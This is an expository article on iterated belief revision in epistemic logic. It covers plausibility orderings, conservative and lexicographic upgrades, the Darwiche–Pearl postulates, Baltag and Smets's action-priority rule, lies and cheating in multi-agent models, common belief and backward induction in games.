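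The adjusted definition has a compensating advantage in automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that will give agents certain knowledge or beliefs. Suppose there is one agent and one coin, and tails-states and heads-states alternate down the ranking. With the original safe belief, each number of levels from two up gives a distinct model, so the program may have to search infinitely many models. After the adjustment, these models all reduce to one with a single tails-state above a single heads-state. With finitely many basic facts, a single agent then has only finitely many distinct models, so a program can always determine whether a plan exists. With several agents, the problem is undecidable in general, even when the goal concerns only knowledge.

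## How new information changes the ordering

After revising its beliefs, an agent needs a new plausibility ordering before it can revise them again. The old ordering and the new information determine only which states are most plausible in the new ordering. The order of the remaining states depends on a further rule, so two agents who start with the same ordering but use different rules can disagree after learning the same two pieces of information.

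For example, suppose Ann expects the library to be open and thinks it is raining outside. Let p be "the library is closed" and q be "it is raining". Her cell contains four states, which she ranks as follows:

¬pq < ¬p¬q < pq < p¬q.

She reads on the library's website that it is closed (p), then looks out of the window and sees that it is not raining (¬q). After she learns p, pq must come first because it was the most plausible p-state, so she believes that the library is closed and that it is raining. Her old ordering does not determine where the other three states go.

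### Three operations

The most common rules are these, where P is the news and each rule applies separately within each information cell:

- Deletion keeps only the P-states, in their old order.
- Lexicographic upgrade moves all the P-states ahead of all the others, and keeps the old order within each of the two groups.
- Conservative upgrade moves only the most plausible P-states to the front, and keeps the old order among all the remaining states.

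Deletion suits hard information, while the two upgrades suit information that the agent accepts but may later give up. Both upgrades are older than their current names. Craig Boutilier proposed the conservative rule, also called natural or minimal revision, for a single agent in 1993. Abhaya Nayak studied the lexicographic rule, which Hans Rott calls moderate revision, in 1994.

| Operation | Ordering after p | Ordering after p and then ¬q | Final beliefs |
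|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | pq < p¬q | p¬q | closed, not raining |
| Lexicographic upgrade | pq < p¬q < ¬pq < ¬p¬q | p¬q < ¬p¬q < pq < ¬pq | closed, not raining |
| Conservative upgrade | pq < ¬pq < ¬p¬q < p¬q | ¬p¬q < pq < ¬pq < p¬q | open, not raining |

All three rules lead Ann to believe p and q after the first piece of news. After the second, under the conservative rule, she again believes that the library is open, although all she has learned since reading the notice is that the weather is dry. The rule left p¬q in last place, so when she rules out rain, the library is open in the most plausible remaining state.

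When φ and ψ are plain facts, the original ordering and the rule together determine what the agent believes after learning φ and then ψ.

| Operation | Beliefs after φ and then ψ |
|---|---|
| Deletion | those conditional on φ∧ψ |
| Lexicographic upgrade | those conditional on φ∧ψ if the agent considers φ∧ψ possible, otherwise those conditional on ψ |
| Conservative upgrade | those conditional on φ∧ψ if ψ is compatible with the beliefs conditional on φ, otherwise those conditional on ψ |

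Under the conservative rule, if ψ is true at one of the states that moved to the front, the best ψ-states are now the best states where φ and ψ are both true. If ψ is true at none of the states that moved, the order of the ψ-states has not changed, and the agent's beliefs given ψ are the same as if the agent had never learned φ.

The rules also differ in how hard their results are to compute. If an agent starts with all states tied and upgrades lexicographically, one can compare two states by finding the latest report that is true at one and false at the other. Under the conservative rule, one must also know whether each state was among the best when each report came in. *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (2025) proves that comparing two states after three conservative revisions can be as hard as establishing that one formula is satisfiable and another is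 not.

### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl extended the AGM postulates with four postulates for repeated revision. Each corresponds to a condition on how the ordering changes when the agent learns α (Rott 2007, *Bounded Revision*).

| | After learning α and then β | Condition on the ordering |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If β entails α, the agent's beliefs are the same as on learning β alone | The α-states keep their order among themselves |
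| DP2 | If β contradicts α, they are again the same as on learning β alone | The states where α is false keep their order among themselves |
| DP3 | If the agent would believe α on learning β alone, it believes α | An α-state that was more plausible than a state where α is false remains so |
| DP4 | If the agent would not believe ¬α on learning β alone, it does not believe ¬α | An α-state that was at least as plausible as a state where α is false remains so |

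Both upgrades satisfy all four. Deletion violates DP2, because an agent that has deleted the states where the library is open has no states left if it then learns that the library is open. Full-meet revision, which puts the best α-states first and makes all the others tie, also violates DP2. If Ann learned that the library was closed and then that it was open after all, she would no longer have a view about the rain, whereas she would still believe in it if she had learned only that the library was open.

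The postulates do not settle whether Ann should still believe that the library is closed. After she learns p, pq must come first, and DP2 keeps ¬pq ahead of ¬p¬q. DP3 and DP4 impose nothing, because no p-state was as plausible as any state where p is false. So p¬q can go anywhere behind pq, which allows five orderings:

1. pq < p¬q < ¬pq < ¬p¬q
2. pq, then p¬q and ¬pq tied, then ¬p¬q
3. pq < ¬pq < p¬q < ¬p¬q
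4. pq < ¬pq, then p¬q and ¬p¬q tied
5. pq < ¬pq < ¬p¬q < p¬q

The first is the lexicographic result and the last is the conservative one. When Ann sees that it is not raining, under the first three she still believes that the library is closed, under the fourth she is undecided, and under the fifth she believes that it is open.

Several authors have therefore proposed stronger postulates, of which the best known is Independence. It requires an agent that learns α and then β to believe α unless it would have believed ¬α on learning β alone. This excludes some conservative upgrades. Suppose Ann had ranked ¬pq first and pq second, with p¬q and ¬p¬q tied behind them. On learning only that it was not raining, she would have had no view about the library, so Independence requires her to keep believing that it is closed. Under the conservative rule, the tie remains and she becomes undecided. Richard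 Booth and Thomas Meyer's restrained revision (2006) is a conservative upgrade that also breaks such ties in favour of the new information. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) extends the Darwiche–Pearl postulates and Independence to several agents.

But Independence does not help with the original example. Ann would have believed that the library was open on learning only that it was dry, so Independence allows her to drop her belief that it is closed, and under restrained revision she does. One way to guarantee that she keeps this belief is to require every state where the news is true to come before every state where it is false. Given the conditions for DP1 and DP2, only lexicographic upgrade meets this requirement.

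Meng, Long and colleagues (2025), in *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras*, see the looseness of the postulates as a practical problem. Programs that manage a city's traffic together and start with the same beliefs should still agree after receiving the same report. The postulates do not ensure this, because they allow each program to follow a different revision rule.

### Too conservative or too radical

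Rott thinks both upgrades are defective. Under the conservative rule, the agent accepts news so weakly that it loses the news as soon as a later report conflicts with its new beliefs, while under the lexicographic rule it accepts every report too firmly.

The first complaint has support from learning theory. In *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) study when an agent that receives an endless stream of true observations will settle permanently on the actual state. One of their examples has three states, which we can picture as a bag containing only cherries, only plums, or both. Someone repeatedly draws a fruit, shows it to the agent and puts it back. The agent must start by ranking "both" as the least plausible state. Otherwise, if the bag held only cherries, the agent might never settle on that state, because "both" also fits every draw.

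With this ranking, deletion and lexicographic upgrade lead the agent to the right answer once it has seen one fruit of each kind. Under the conservative rule, each cherry moves "only cherries" to the front and each plum moves "only plums" to the front. "Both" never comes first, so if the bag holds both fruits, the agent keeps switching between the two wrong answers forever.

The conservative rule does better if there are finitely many states and the agent can observe that a proposition is false as well as that it is true. Baccini and colleagues prove that an agent that starts with all states tied then always succeeds, provided that every observation is correct. It can fail if finitely many observations are wrong, even if the agent later receives a correction for each. For example, if the actual state is p¬q, the agent might hear q, ¬p, p, and from then on only ¬q. The two ¬q-states stay tied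 at the bottom while the agent hears ¬p and p, so they move to the front together when it hears ¬q. From then on the agent has no belief about whether p is true, although it heard p. Deletion does even worse, because the first error removes the actual state. Lexicographic upgrade gives the same ordering as if the errors had never occurred.

However, it can be reasonable to give up a report when something else turns out to be false. In an example from *Iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2025), a postman tells a hunter that he has seen a red bird in a thicket. When the hunter finds no bird there, he also stops believing that it is red. A zoologist who has read that red birds are spreading through the region has no reason to do this. The conservative rule treats all news as the hunter treats the postman's report, but the notice about the library is not that kind of report.

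The second complaint is also right in some cases. Suppose Ann's cell has a fifth state, the least plausible, where a flood has closed the library. She reads the notice, upgrades lexicographically, and then hears from a librarian that the library is open unless there has been a flood. She concludes that there has been a flood, because every state where the library is closed is now more plausible than every state where it is open. This is sensible if the website is reliable, but if it is often out of date, she should conclude that the notice was wrong.

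Rott's bounded revision lies between the two rules. The news α comes with a reference sentence δ, and the agent accepts α as long as δ holds along with it, "and just a little more". More exactly, the agent takes the smallest sphere that contains an α-state where δ is false, or the largest sphere if no sphere does, and moves all the α-states in it to the front, in their old order.

Suppose Ann considers rain most plausible, then dry weather, then snow, and ranks every state where the library is open ahead of every state where it is closed. She learns that the library is closed, with "it is raining" as the reference sentence. The first sphere containing a state where the library is closed and it is not raining extends to "closed and dry". The closed states in that sphere, "closed and rainy" and "closed and dry", move to the front, while "closed and snowy" stays last. If Ann then sees that it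 is dry, she still believes that the library is closed, but if she sees snow, she concludes that the library is open.

Bounded revision is conservative upgrade when the reference sentence is a contradiction and lexicographic upgrade when it is a tautology. It satisfies all four Darwiche–Pearl postulates. The reference sentence affects how firmly the agent holds its beliefs immediately after the news, but not which beliefs it holds. Revision by comparison, an earlier proposal by Eduardo Fermé and Rott, requires the agent to accept α at least as firmly as δ. In *Two-Dimensional Belief Change*, Rott (2007) gives as a reason to prefer bounded revision that revision by comparison violates the Darwiche–Pearl postulates.

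Bounded revision gives the agent more options, but Rott acknowledges that there is no general method for choosing among them. One candidate is to choose according to trust in the source. Rodenhäuser (2014), in *A Matter of Trust*, starts from an example of Wolfgang Spohn's, in which a person learns that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle from a sensationalist newspaper, from an article in *Nature*, or by going there and seeing them. The information is the same each time, but its firmness differs. Rodenhäuser represents trust in a source as a plan for changing one's ordering on hearing from it. He suggests comparing firmness by checking whether one source makes another redundant. Seeing the tigers makes the newspaper report redundant, but not the other way round.

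By this test, deletion is firmer than lexicographic upgrade, which is firmer than conservative upgrade. After a lexicographic upgrade with a plain fact, a conservative upgrade with the same fact changes nothing, whereas a lexicographic upgrade after a conservative one usually does change something. On this view, neither upgrade is too radical or too conservative in itself, but it would be a mistake to use one of them for every source.

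### The action-priority rule

Baltag and Smets use a single rule and put the differences into the description of the news, which is a second plausibility model with actions in place of states. Each action has a precondition, a proposition that must be true for the action to happen. σ < τ means that an agent told that one of these two actions was happening would believe it was σ.

In Ann's case there are two actions. One is an accurate notice, whose precondition is that the library is closed, and the other is a mistaken notice, whose precondition is that it is open. Ann finds the accurate notice more plausible. The new model comes from the old one in three steps:

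1. Pair each state with each action whose precondition is true there. These pairs are the new states.
2. Let the same basic facts be true at (s, σ) as at s, since the news does not change them.
3. Let (s, σ) ≤ (t, τ) if either σ < τ and the agent cannot tell s from t, or σ and τ are equally plausible and s ≤ t.

The accurate notice combines with the states pq and p¬q, and the mistaken one with ¬pq and ¬p¬q. The lexicographic upgrade puts the first two pairs before the others and keeps the old order within each group.

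Baltag and Smets use three cases to motivate the third step. If Ann finds one action more plausible than another, this overrides her earlier ranking of the states. If a notice is as likely to be mistaken as accurate, she keeps her old ranking. If she could already tell two states apart, she still can. Actions take priority because her belief about the notice is current, while her ranking of the states is from the past, and the point of accepting news is to revise past beliefs. This does not mean that she is surer about the notice than about the library.

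Deletion uses one action, with P as its precondition. Conservative upgrade with one agent uses two. The more plausible action has the precondition that the actual state is among the agent's most plausible P-states, and the other has the negation of that precondition. With n agents, conservative upgrade uses 2ⁿ actions, one for each set of agents, because a state may be among the most plausible P-states for some agents and not for others.

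A conservative upgrade with P is therefore a lexicographic upgrade with a stronger proposition. When the conservative Ann reads that the library is closed, she in effect accepts that it is closed and that it is raining, because she would have expected rain if it were closed. When she sees that it is dry, this conjunction turns out to be false, and what she read no longer supports her belief that the library is closed. Bounded revision is also a lexicographic upgrade, with the proposition that α is true and the actual state lies in the sphere that Rott's rule selects.

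The rule yields a law for safe belief. Write [σ]φ for "if σ can happen, φ is true after it", and pre(σ) for the precondition of σ. Then:

[σ]□φ ↔ (pre(σ) → (K[τ]φ for every τ < σ, and □[τ]φ for every τ as plausible as σ)).

The law follows from the third step. A pair (t, τ) can be at least as plausible as (s, σ) only if τ is at least as plausible as σ. If τ is more plausible than σ, this holds for every t in the cell of s where τ can happen, so the agent must already know that φ would be true after τ. If τ and σ are equally plausible, it holds only when t ≤ s, so the agent only needs to safely believe this.

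Suppose that the library is in fact open and it is raining, so the notice is mistaken. Before Ann reads it, her belief that it is raining is safe, because the actual state, ¬pq, is her most plausible one. She finds an accurate notice more plausible than a mistaken one, so after reading it she ranks p¬q, where the library is closed and it is dry, above ¬pq. She still believes, truly, that it is raining, but the belief is no longer safe. If she learned, correctly, that "the library is closed" and "it is raining" are not both true, she would conclude that it was dry. Her belief would have stayed safe only if she had known beforehand that it was raining if the library was closed, and she did not know this, since p¬q was in her cell.

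By a similar law, the agent knows φ after σ if, whenever σ can happen, it already knows that φ would be true after every action it cannot tell from σ. These laws let us rewrite any formula about what will be true after an action as a formula about present knowledge and safe belief, so the logic with actions is decidable and no more expressive than the logic without them. Unlike conditional belief, formulas about actions describe the situation after the agent has learned something. More recently, *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) uses a plausibility model of events to represent testimony that an agent accepts without treating it as certain.

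### Orderings or numbers

Baltag and Smets claim that, given their reading of the ordering, the action-priority rule is "the only reasonable choice". The main alternatives use numbers. In 1988 Spohn proposed giving each state a rank, with 0 for the most plausible states and higher numbers for less plausible ones. To learn P with strength n, the agent lowers the ranks of all P-states by one constant so that the lowest becomes 0, and shifts the ranks of all other states by a separate constant so that the lowest becomes n. In 2003 Guillaume Aucher extended this approach by ranking actions too. His rule adds the ranks of actions to those of states, then rescales. Hans van Ditmarsch explored many other formulas.

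If the strength of the news exceeds every rank in the model, Spohn's rule has the same effect as lexicographic upgrade. With weaker news, the result depends on the gaps between ranks. In the next table, three versions of Ann with the same ordering learn p with strength 1. All three initially assign ranks 0, 1 and 2 to ¬pq, ¬p¬q and pq.

| Rank of p¬q before | Ranks after learning p (pq, ¬pq, ¬p¬q, p¬q) | On then learning ¬q |
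|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 1 | believes the library is closed |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 2 | undecided |
| 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | believes the library is open |

Baltag and Smets object that nobody has given a clear reason for preferring one formula to another. They also read the ordering as only a record of yes-or-no answers. The three versions of Ann give the same answers, so on this reading nothing in their beliefs could explain why they react differently.

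On this reading, there is a good argument for the claim. Suppose the order of two pairs may depend only on how the agent ranks the two states and the two actions, and that a preference between the actions overrides a conflicting ranking of the states. That preference should then also decide the order when the states are tied or the two rankings agree. If the actions are tied, only the ranking of the states can decide the order. These cases cover every possibility for states the agent cannot tell apart, and together they are the action-priority rule. Meng and colleagues report that Salem Benferhat and colleagues proved a similar result in 2000, that revision has a unique outcome when the new information is itself an ordering.

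But the argument assumes that a preference between actions always wins, however slight it is. Van Benthem and Smets notice the same feature in the AGM postulate of Success, which lets the latest report override much earlier experience. Defenders of ranks think some news should count for less. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) includes a rule for mild evidence, which makes every state where the news is false slightly less plausible. If Ann's four states start with ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each mild report that the library is closed adds 1 to the states where it is open, then she still thinks it is open after one report, is undecided after two, and believes it is closed after three.

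The action-priority rule cannot reproduce the middle stage. Two pairs are equally plausible only if both their states and their actions were equally plausible, so the rule never creates a tie between states that the agent ranked differently. With suitable preconditions, a modeller can put Ann's four states in any strict order. But because her initial ordering has no ties, her most plausible states after any action all agree on the basic facts, so she is never undecided about the library or the rain.

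Baltag and Smets left open which policies their rule can simulate, but one limit is that it cannot make two states tie once the agent has ranked them apart. Liberatore proves that the lexicographic, conservative and restrained rules have the same limit. Each of them can still reach any ordering from complete ignorance, where all states are tied, through a suitable series of reports. Some other rules can create ties between states ranked apart, including full-meet revision, although it violates DP2. Even these rules cannot return an agent to complete ignorance if they satisfy Success and ignore tautologies. If all states were tied after a revision by A, Success would make A true at all of them, so A would be a tautology and the revision would have changed nothing.

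So the action-priority rule is the only reasonable choice for news that an agent accepts outright, if the agent's state of belief is only an ordering. It is inadequate for an agent whose confidence should fall gradually or who should sometimes suspend judgement. Ranks handle both cases, but they require more information. Rott considers ranking functions powerful but doubts that meaningful numbers for them are easy to obtain. Ann can say that a closed library would surprise her more than dry weather, but she would find it hard to say whether a closed library on a dry day has rank 3, 4 or 5, and her later beliefs depend on the answer.

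## Several agents: beliefs about beliefs, lies and common belief

Ann was the only agent when she revised her beliefs about the library. When several agents share a model, news can also change what they believe about one another, and these changes depend partly on states that one of them has already ruled out.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Alice believes something about Bob's beliefs exactly when it is true at all the most plausible states in her cell. After Bob secretly looks at the coin, the actual state is h₁ and Alice ranks the states h₀ < t₀ < h₁ < t₁, where the subscript 1 means that Bob has looked. His cells are {h₀, t₀}, {h₁} and {t₁}. At h₀, Alice's most plausible state, Bob believes that the coin lies heads up but does not know it, so this is what Alice believes about him.

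At h₁ Bob has ruled out the other three states. If a modeller deleted them, only h₁ would remain. Alice would then know that the coin lies heads up and that Bob has looked, and Bob would know that she knows this. But in the story Bob knows that she suspects nothing. She suspects nothing because h₀ is her most plausible state, so h₀ must stay in the model even though Bob is certain that it is not actual.

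Two agents can also respond differently to the same news, and their beliefs about each other then depend on who trusts whom. Smets's lecture slides *Dynamic Epistemic and Doxastic Logics* give an example with two children who both have mud in their hair. Child 1 stands behind child 2 and can see his hair, but child 2 cannot see child 1's, and neither can see his own. In state dc, child 1 is dirty and child 2 is clean, and the other states are named the same way. Each child thinks he is probably clean, and child 2 is surer that he himself is clean than that child 1 is. So child 2 ranks the states cc < dc < cd < dd, while child 1 has two cells, with cc < dc in one and cd < dd in the other.

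Their older sister says that at least one of them is dirty. If both children trust her strongly and know this about each other, each performs a lexicographic upgrade, which moves cc to the bottom of its cell. Child 2 now finds dc most plausible. He believes that child 1 is dirty and, since child 1 now ranks dc above cc, that child 1 has realised it. If child 1 instead openly treats everything his sister says as a made-up story, only child 2's ordering changes. Child 2 still believes that child 1 is dirty, but he also believes that child 1 thinks himself clean.

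### Bob's lie

Bob now tells Alice that he looked at the coin and saw tails. Baltag and Smets, in their chapter in Bonanno and colleagues, assume that the lie succeeds: Alice believes Bob even though he has just admitted to breaking the rules. They use two actions. The precondition of an honest announcement is that Bob knows the coin lies tails up, which is true only at t₁. The precondition of a lie is that he does not know this, which is true at the other three states. Bob can tell the two actions apart, but Alice cannot, and she finds an honest announcement more plausible. By the action-priority rule, t₁ moves to the front and the other states keep their order:

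t₁ < h₀ < t₀ < h₁.

Alice now believes that the coin lies tails up, that Bob knows this, and that he has looked. She is right only that he has looked, and the actual state has dropped from third place to last in her plausibility ordering. The new ordering also determines what she would believe if she learned more.

| Alice then learns | Most plausible state | Her belief about the coin | Her belief about Bob |
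|---|---|---|---|
| nothing more | t₁ | tails | he looked |
| that Bob looked | t₁ | tails | he looked |
| that the coin lies heads up | h₀ | heads | he did not look |
| that Bob does not know that it lies tails up | h₀ | heads | he did not look |
| that Bob looked and that the coin lies heads up | h₁ | heads | he looked |

When Alice learns that Bob's report was false, she wrongly concludes that he never looked, because she had always found this more plausible than that he had cheated. Her earlier belief that he looked was therefore true but not safe.

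The same two actions would also describe an honest report. If t₁ were the actual state, Bob would be telling the truth, and Alice's ordering would change in the same way. If she had found a lie more plausible than an honest announcement, the rule would have kept her existing order, with h₀, t₀ and h₁ ahead of t₁, and Bob's lie would have changed none of her beliefs about the coin.

### Muddy children who cheat

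Before plausibility models, logicians modelled such actions with belief arrows alone. Each agent had arrows between states and arrows between actions. After the action, an arrow led from one state–action pair to another if arrows had led from the first state to the second and from the first action to the second. This product update correctly describes how Alice comes to be deceived. But if she later learns something that contradicts her false belief, the news removes every state her arrows lead to, and she believes everything, as agents with KD45 beliefs did after surprising news.

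The Muddy Children puzzle shows this failure with higher-order beliefs. Baltag and Smets solved a version with cheating in their 2006 paper, and Smets's slides give the following version. Children 1 and 2 are dirty and child 3 is clean, so the actual state is ddc. Each child sees the other two but not himself, and finds it equally plausible that he is clean or dirty. Their father, whom nobody doubts, says at least one of them is dirty, which eliminates ccc. He then asks them whether they know they are dirty.

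If nobody cheats, all three say in the first round that they do not know. A child who saw two clean heads would know that he was dirty, so these answers eliminate every state with exactly one dirty child, leaving ddd, ddc, dcd and cdd. Child 1 sees that child 2 is dirty and child 3 is clean, and only ddc fits, so he now knows that he is dirty. Child 2 knows that he is dirty for the same reason. When they say so in the second round, child 3 can rule out ddd, where they would not have known, and learns that he is clean.

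Now suppose that, before the first round, children 1 and 2 secretly tell each other that they are dirty, and child 3 suspects nothing. In the first round, both say they know whether they are dirty, and child 3 says he does not. Under the product update, child 3's arrows lead only to states in which there was no secret conversation. Children 1 and 2 could not both know this early in any of those states, since each would have to see two clean heads. The answers delete all these states, so child 3 believes everything.

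With plausibility orderings, child 3's cell contains four states. Nobody has cheated in the two most plausible states, and the other children have cheated in the two less plausible ones. Each pair consists of a ddc state and a ddd state. The answers eliminate the first pair, so child 3 concludes that the others cheated. He still has no belief about whether his own hair is dirty, because cheats could have given these answers either way. If the others had answered honestly, he would have learned whether it was dirty in the second round.

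This solution requires child 3 to consider cheating implausible but possible. If he had been absolutely certain that the others would not cheat, he would have been like the dogmatist with a false belief, whom no plausibility model can describe.

### Common belief

Before his lie, Alice and Bob both believed that the coin lay heads up, both believed that they both believed it, and so on without end. This is common belief, the counterpart of the common knowledge in Aumann's theorem. Eφ means "everyone believes φ" and Cφ means "φ is common belief". Cφ is true when Eφ, EEφ, EEEφ and so on are all true.

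No formula can be infinitely long, so the axioms must describe C indirectly. Board adds a fixed-point axiom and an induction rule to his logic of conditional belief:

- Fixed-point axiom: Cφ → E(φ ∧ Cφ).
- Induction rule: from φ → E(ψ ∧ φ), infer φ → Cψ.

By the fixed-point axiom, if φ is common belief, everyone believes φ and also believes that φ is common belief. Applying the axiom again inside E gives EEφ, and so on. The induction rule lets us prove that something is common belief. Suppose we have proved that whenever φ is true, everyone believes both ψ and φ. Since they believe φ and everything provable, they also believe that everyone believes ψ. Repeating the argument gives every further level, so ψ is common belief whenever φ is true. Board proves that adding E, the axiom and the rule to any of his four systems gives a complete logic of common belief for the corresponding models.

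A formula φ is common belief at a state s if φ is true at every state reachable from s in one or more steps. Each step goes from a state to one of the most plausible states in some agent's cell at that state. After the secret look, Bob's step from h₁ leads back to h₁, Alice's leads to h₀, and both agents' steps from h₀ stay there. The coin lies heads up at both states, so heads is common belief at h₁. After the lie, Alice's step from h₁ leads to t₁, and neither heads nor tails is common belief.

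Common belief satisfies positive introspection but need not satisfy negative introspection, contrary to Board's remark that his axiom and rule together give it all the properties of individual belief. Bob's lie is a counterexample. At h₁, tails is not common belief, since Bob knows that the coin is heads up. If negative introspection held, it would be common belief that tails is not common belief, so Alice would believe this. But she believes that tails is common belief, because it is common belief at t₁, her most plausible state.

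Bonanno and Nehring (1999), in *Common Belief with the Logic of Individual Belief*, give a two-state model with the same pattern of arrows. They also identify the exact condition that restores negative introspection, which is that nobody wrongly believes something to be common belief:

BᵢCφ → Cφ, for every agent i.

Suppose first that common belief is negatively introspective and φ is not common belief. Then each agent believes that φ is not common belief and, being consistent, does not believe that it is, so the condition holds. Conversely, suppose that the condition holds and φ is not common belief. By the condition, no agent believes that φ is common belief. By individual negative introspection, each agent believes that it does not believe this. Each agent also believes that if φ were common belief, the agent would believe that it was, and therefore believes that φ is not common belief.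 So whenever φ is not common belief, everyone believes that it is not, and by the induction rule, it is then common belief that φ is not common belief.

A later paper, *Intersubjective Consistency of Knowledge and Belief* (Bonanno and Nehring 2000), adds information cells and gives the example of a woman who knows that she is an illegitimate child. A man wrongly believes that she is legitimate, and also that this is common belief between them. If he were more cautious and thought it possible that she believed herself illegitimate, common belief would again be negatively introspective, because the only proposition that is ever common belief in the modified model is the trivial one that is true at every state.

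When individual beliefs obey KD45, as they do in plausibility models, common belief lacks negative introspection but obeys more laws than consistency and positive introspection. *Common Belief Revisited* (Ågotnes, 2026) gives a complete list. One of the further laws is C(Cφ → φ), which means it is common belief that whatever is common belief is true. This law holds because each step along an agent's belief relation leads to one of that agent's most plausible states, and the relation also links that state to itself. So if φ is common belief at a state reached by such steps, φ is true there.

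The remaining law depends on the number of agents, n. If a state leads to n + 1 different states, it also leads to a single state from which at least two of them are reachable. Suppose there are two agents, and chains of steps lead from s to three different states. Two of the chains must begin with a step by the same agent. Since that agent has the same most plausible states throughout its cell, it can step from the state after s on one of these chains to the state after s on the other. So the state after s on the first chain leads to two of the three. With three agents, three states are not enough. Each agent might be sure of a different story and take it to be common belief, and then no state in one story leads to a state in another. Ågotnes proves that these laws suffice, which settles a question raised by Andreas Herzig, who had conjectured that C(Cφ → φ) would be enough on its own.

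### Moves that a player did not expect

Whether a strategy is rational can depend on what the player would believe at positions she was sure the game would not reach. Bayes' rule doesn't determine these beliefs, because it is undefined for events with probability zero. Stalnaker's 1996 models therefore use plausibility orderings. At such a position, the player believes whatever is true at all the most plausible states where the game reaches it.

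These beliefs are at the centre of a dispute about backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last move. For example, suppose that Alice can stop or continue, then Bob can, then Alice again, with these payoffs:

| Course of play | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stops at once | 1 | 0 |
| Alice continues, Bob stops | 0 | 2 |
| Both continue, then Alice stops | 3 | 1 |
| Both continue, then Alice continues | 2 | 4 |

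Alice does better to stop at the last move. Bob expects this, so he should stop at his move, and Alice expects that, so she should stop at once. According to Board, game theorists generally accepted that common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction, until Philip Reny showed that the possibility of belief change undermines this view. The difficulty is that Bob has to move only if Alice has continued, which he was sure she would not do.

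A model with five states shows how rational players can depart from backward induction. Each player knows his or her own plan.

| State | Alice's plan | Bob's plan |
|---|---|---|
| v (actual) | continue, then stop | continue |
| w | stop at once | continue |
| x | continue twice | continue |
| y | stop at once | stop |
| z | continue, then stop | stop |

Bob ranks w < x < v in one cell and y < z in the other. Alice ranks v < z in one cell and y < w in another, and x is in a cell of its own. At v, Alice believes that Bob will continue, so her plan is her best one. Bob believes that she will stop at once. If she continues, x becomes his most plausible state, and there she would continue again, so he too does best to continue. At w and y, Alice believes that Bob would stop, so stopping at once is rational for her. Bob is rational at w for the same reason as at v, and at y because he would expect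 Alice to stop at the last move. From v, the steps that define common belief lead only to v, w and y. So at v both players are rational and this is common belief, yet Alice gets 3 and Bob gets 1.

The result depends on x, the only state where a player is irrational. If rationality were S5 common knowledge, the model could not contain x. After seeing Alice continue, Bob would then find v most plausible, expect her to stop next, and stop himself. So the backward-induction argument requires Bob to keep believing that Alice is rational after she makes a move he thought a rational Alice would not make.

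Bonanno and Nehring mention another assumption with a similar role, common belief that nobody has any false beliefs. They report that it is crucial where Elchanan Ben-Porath, Stalnaker and others justify backward induction for certain classes of games. The assumption fails at v, where Bob wrongly expects Alice to stop at once and she knows he expects this. If he were right about her plan, he would stop at his move, and she would have no reason to continue.

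Game theorists have also proposed principles for how a player should interpret a surprising move. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi's common strong belief in rationality (2002) is a form of forward induction. A player who strongly believes that an opponent is rational gives up that belief only if no rational plan fits the opponent's moves. Common belief in future rationality is a form of backward induction. At every position, the player believes that the opponents will choose rationally from then on, whatever they have done so far. In the game above, both principles exclude Bob's ordering, which ranks x ahead of v.

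Perea ý Monsuwé (2014), in *Plausibility orderings in dynamic games*, finds that one ordering per player can always characterise all the ways of revising beliefs that common strong belief in rationality allows. In some games, this is not possible for common belief in future rationality.

A small game shows how this can happen. Alice can take a payoff of 2 and end the game, or enter a second stage, where she and Bob each choose *a* or *b* at the same time. If both choose *a*, she gets 3 and he gets 1. If both choose *b*, she gets 1 and he gets 3. Otherwise neither gets anything. Entering and choosing *b* gives her at most 1, which is less than the 2 she could take, so Bob should not expect it before she moves. He may expect her to take the 2, or to enter and choose *a*.

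Suppose she enters. If he strongly believes that she is rational, he must expect *a*, since no rational plan combines entering with *b*. An ordering that ranks "enter and choose *a*" above "enter and choose *b*" gives this result. Under belief in future rationality, it no longer matters that she gave up a payoff of 2. Choosing *b* is rational if she expects him to choose *b*, so he may expect either *a* or *b*. But if "enter and choose *a*" was among the most plausible plans at the start and "enter and choose *b*" was not, then by Vacuity only the first can be most plausible once he learns that she has entered. So no single ordering allows exactly the beliefs that belief in future rationality allows, although each way of revising that it allows may have its own ordering.

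### Agreeing to disagree

Common belief also limits disagreement. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) starts from a version of Aumann's theorem with a weaker premise than common knowledge. An agent p-believes an event if it gives the event a probability of at least p. An event E is common p-belief if there is a true event F such that, whenever F occurs, everyone p-believes both F and E. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, and later Zvika Neeman, proved that if agents with a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors, these differ by at most 1 − p. With common 0.9-belief, for example, the difference is at most 0.1. When p is 1, the posteriors must be equal, as in Aumann's theorem.

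Pacuit and Yang extend the result from probabilities to Friedman and Halpern's plausibility measures, whose values here include a top and a bottom. An agent d-believes an event if its plausibility, given the agent's information, is at least d. Both of their theorems assume a common prior, so that all agents start with the same conditional plausibilities and differ only in their private information. Both also assume a form of addition, with three main requirements:

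- The plausibility of "A or B", when A and B exclude each other, is the sum of their plausibilities, and a sum increases with each of its parts.
- For every value there is another that brings the sum up to the top.
- If the plausibility of E given each of several mutually exclusive events lies between two values, so does its plausibility given that one of those events has occurred.

Their first theorem also needs a multiplication that combines conditional plausibilities as the chain rule combines probabilities. Addition must be associative, and conditioning on "E and F" must be possible whenever E has more than the bottom plausibility given F. Under these conditions, if the posteriors are common d-belief, they differ by at most the gap between the top value and the product of the top value and d.

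The second theorem gives the simpler bound, the gap between the top value and d. It requires two conditions on comparisons instead of multiplication. First, if some event contained in both A and B is at least as plausible given A as given B, and its plausibility given A is not the bottom value, then every event contained in both must be at least as plausible given A as given B. Second, for any event E and any two agents, the plausibility of E given that one agent d-believes E must be comparable with the plausibility of E given that the other agent d-believes E.

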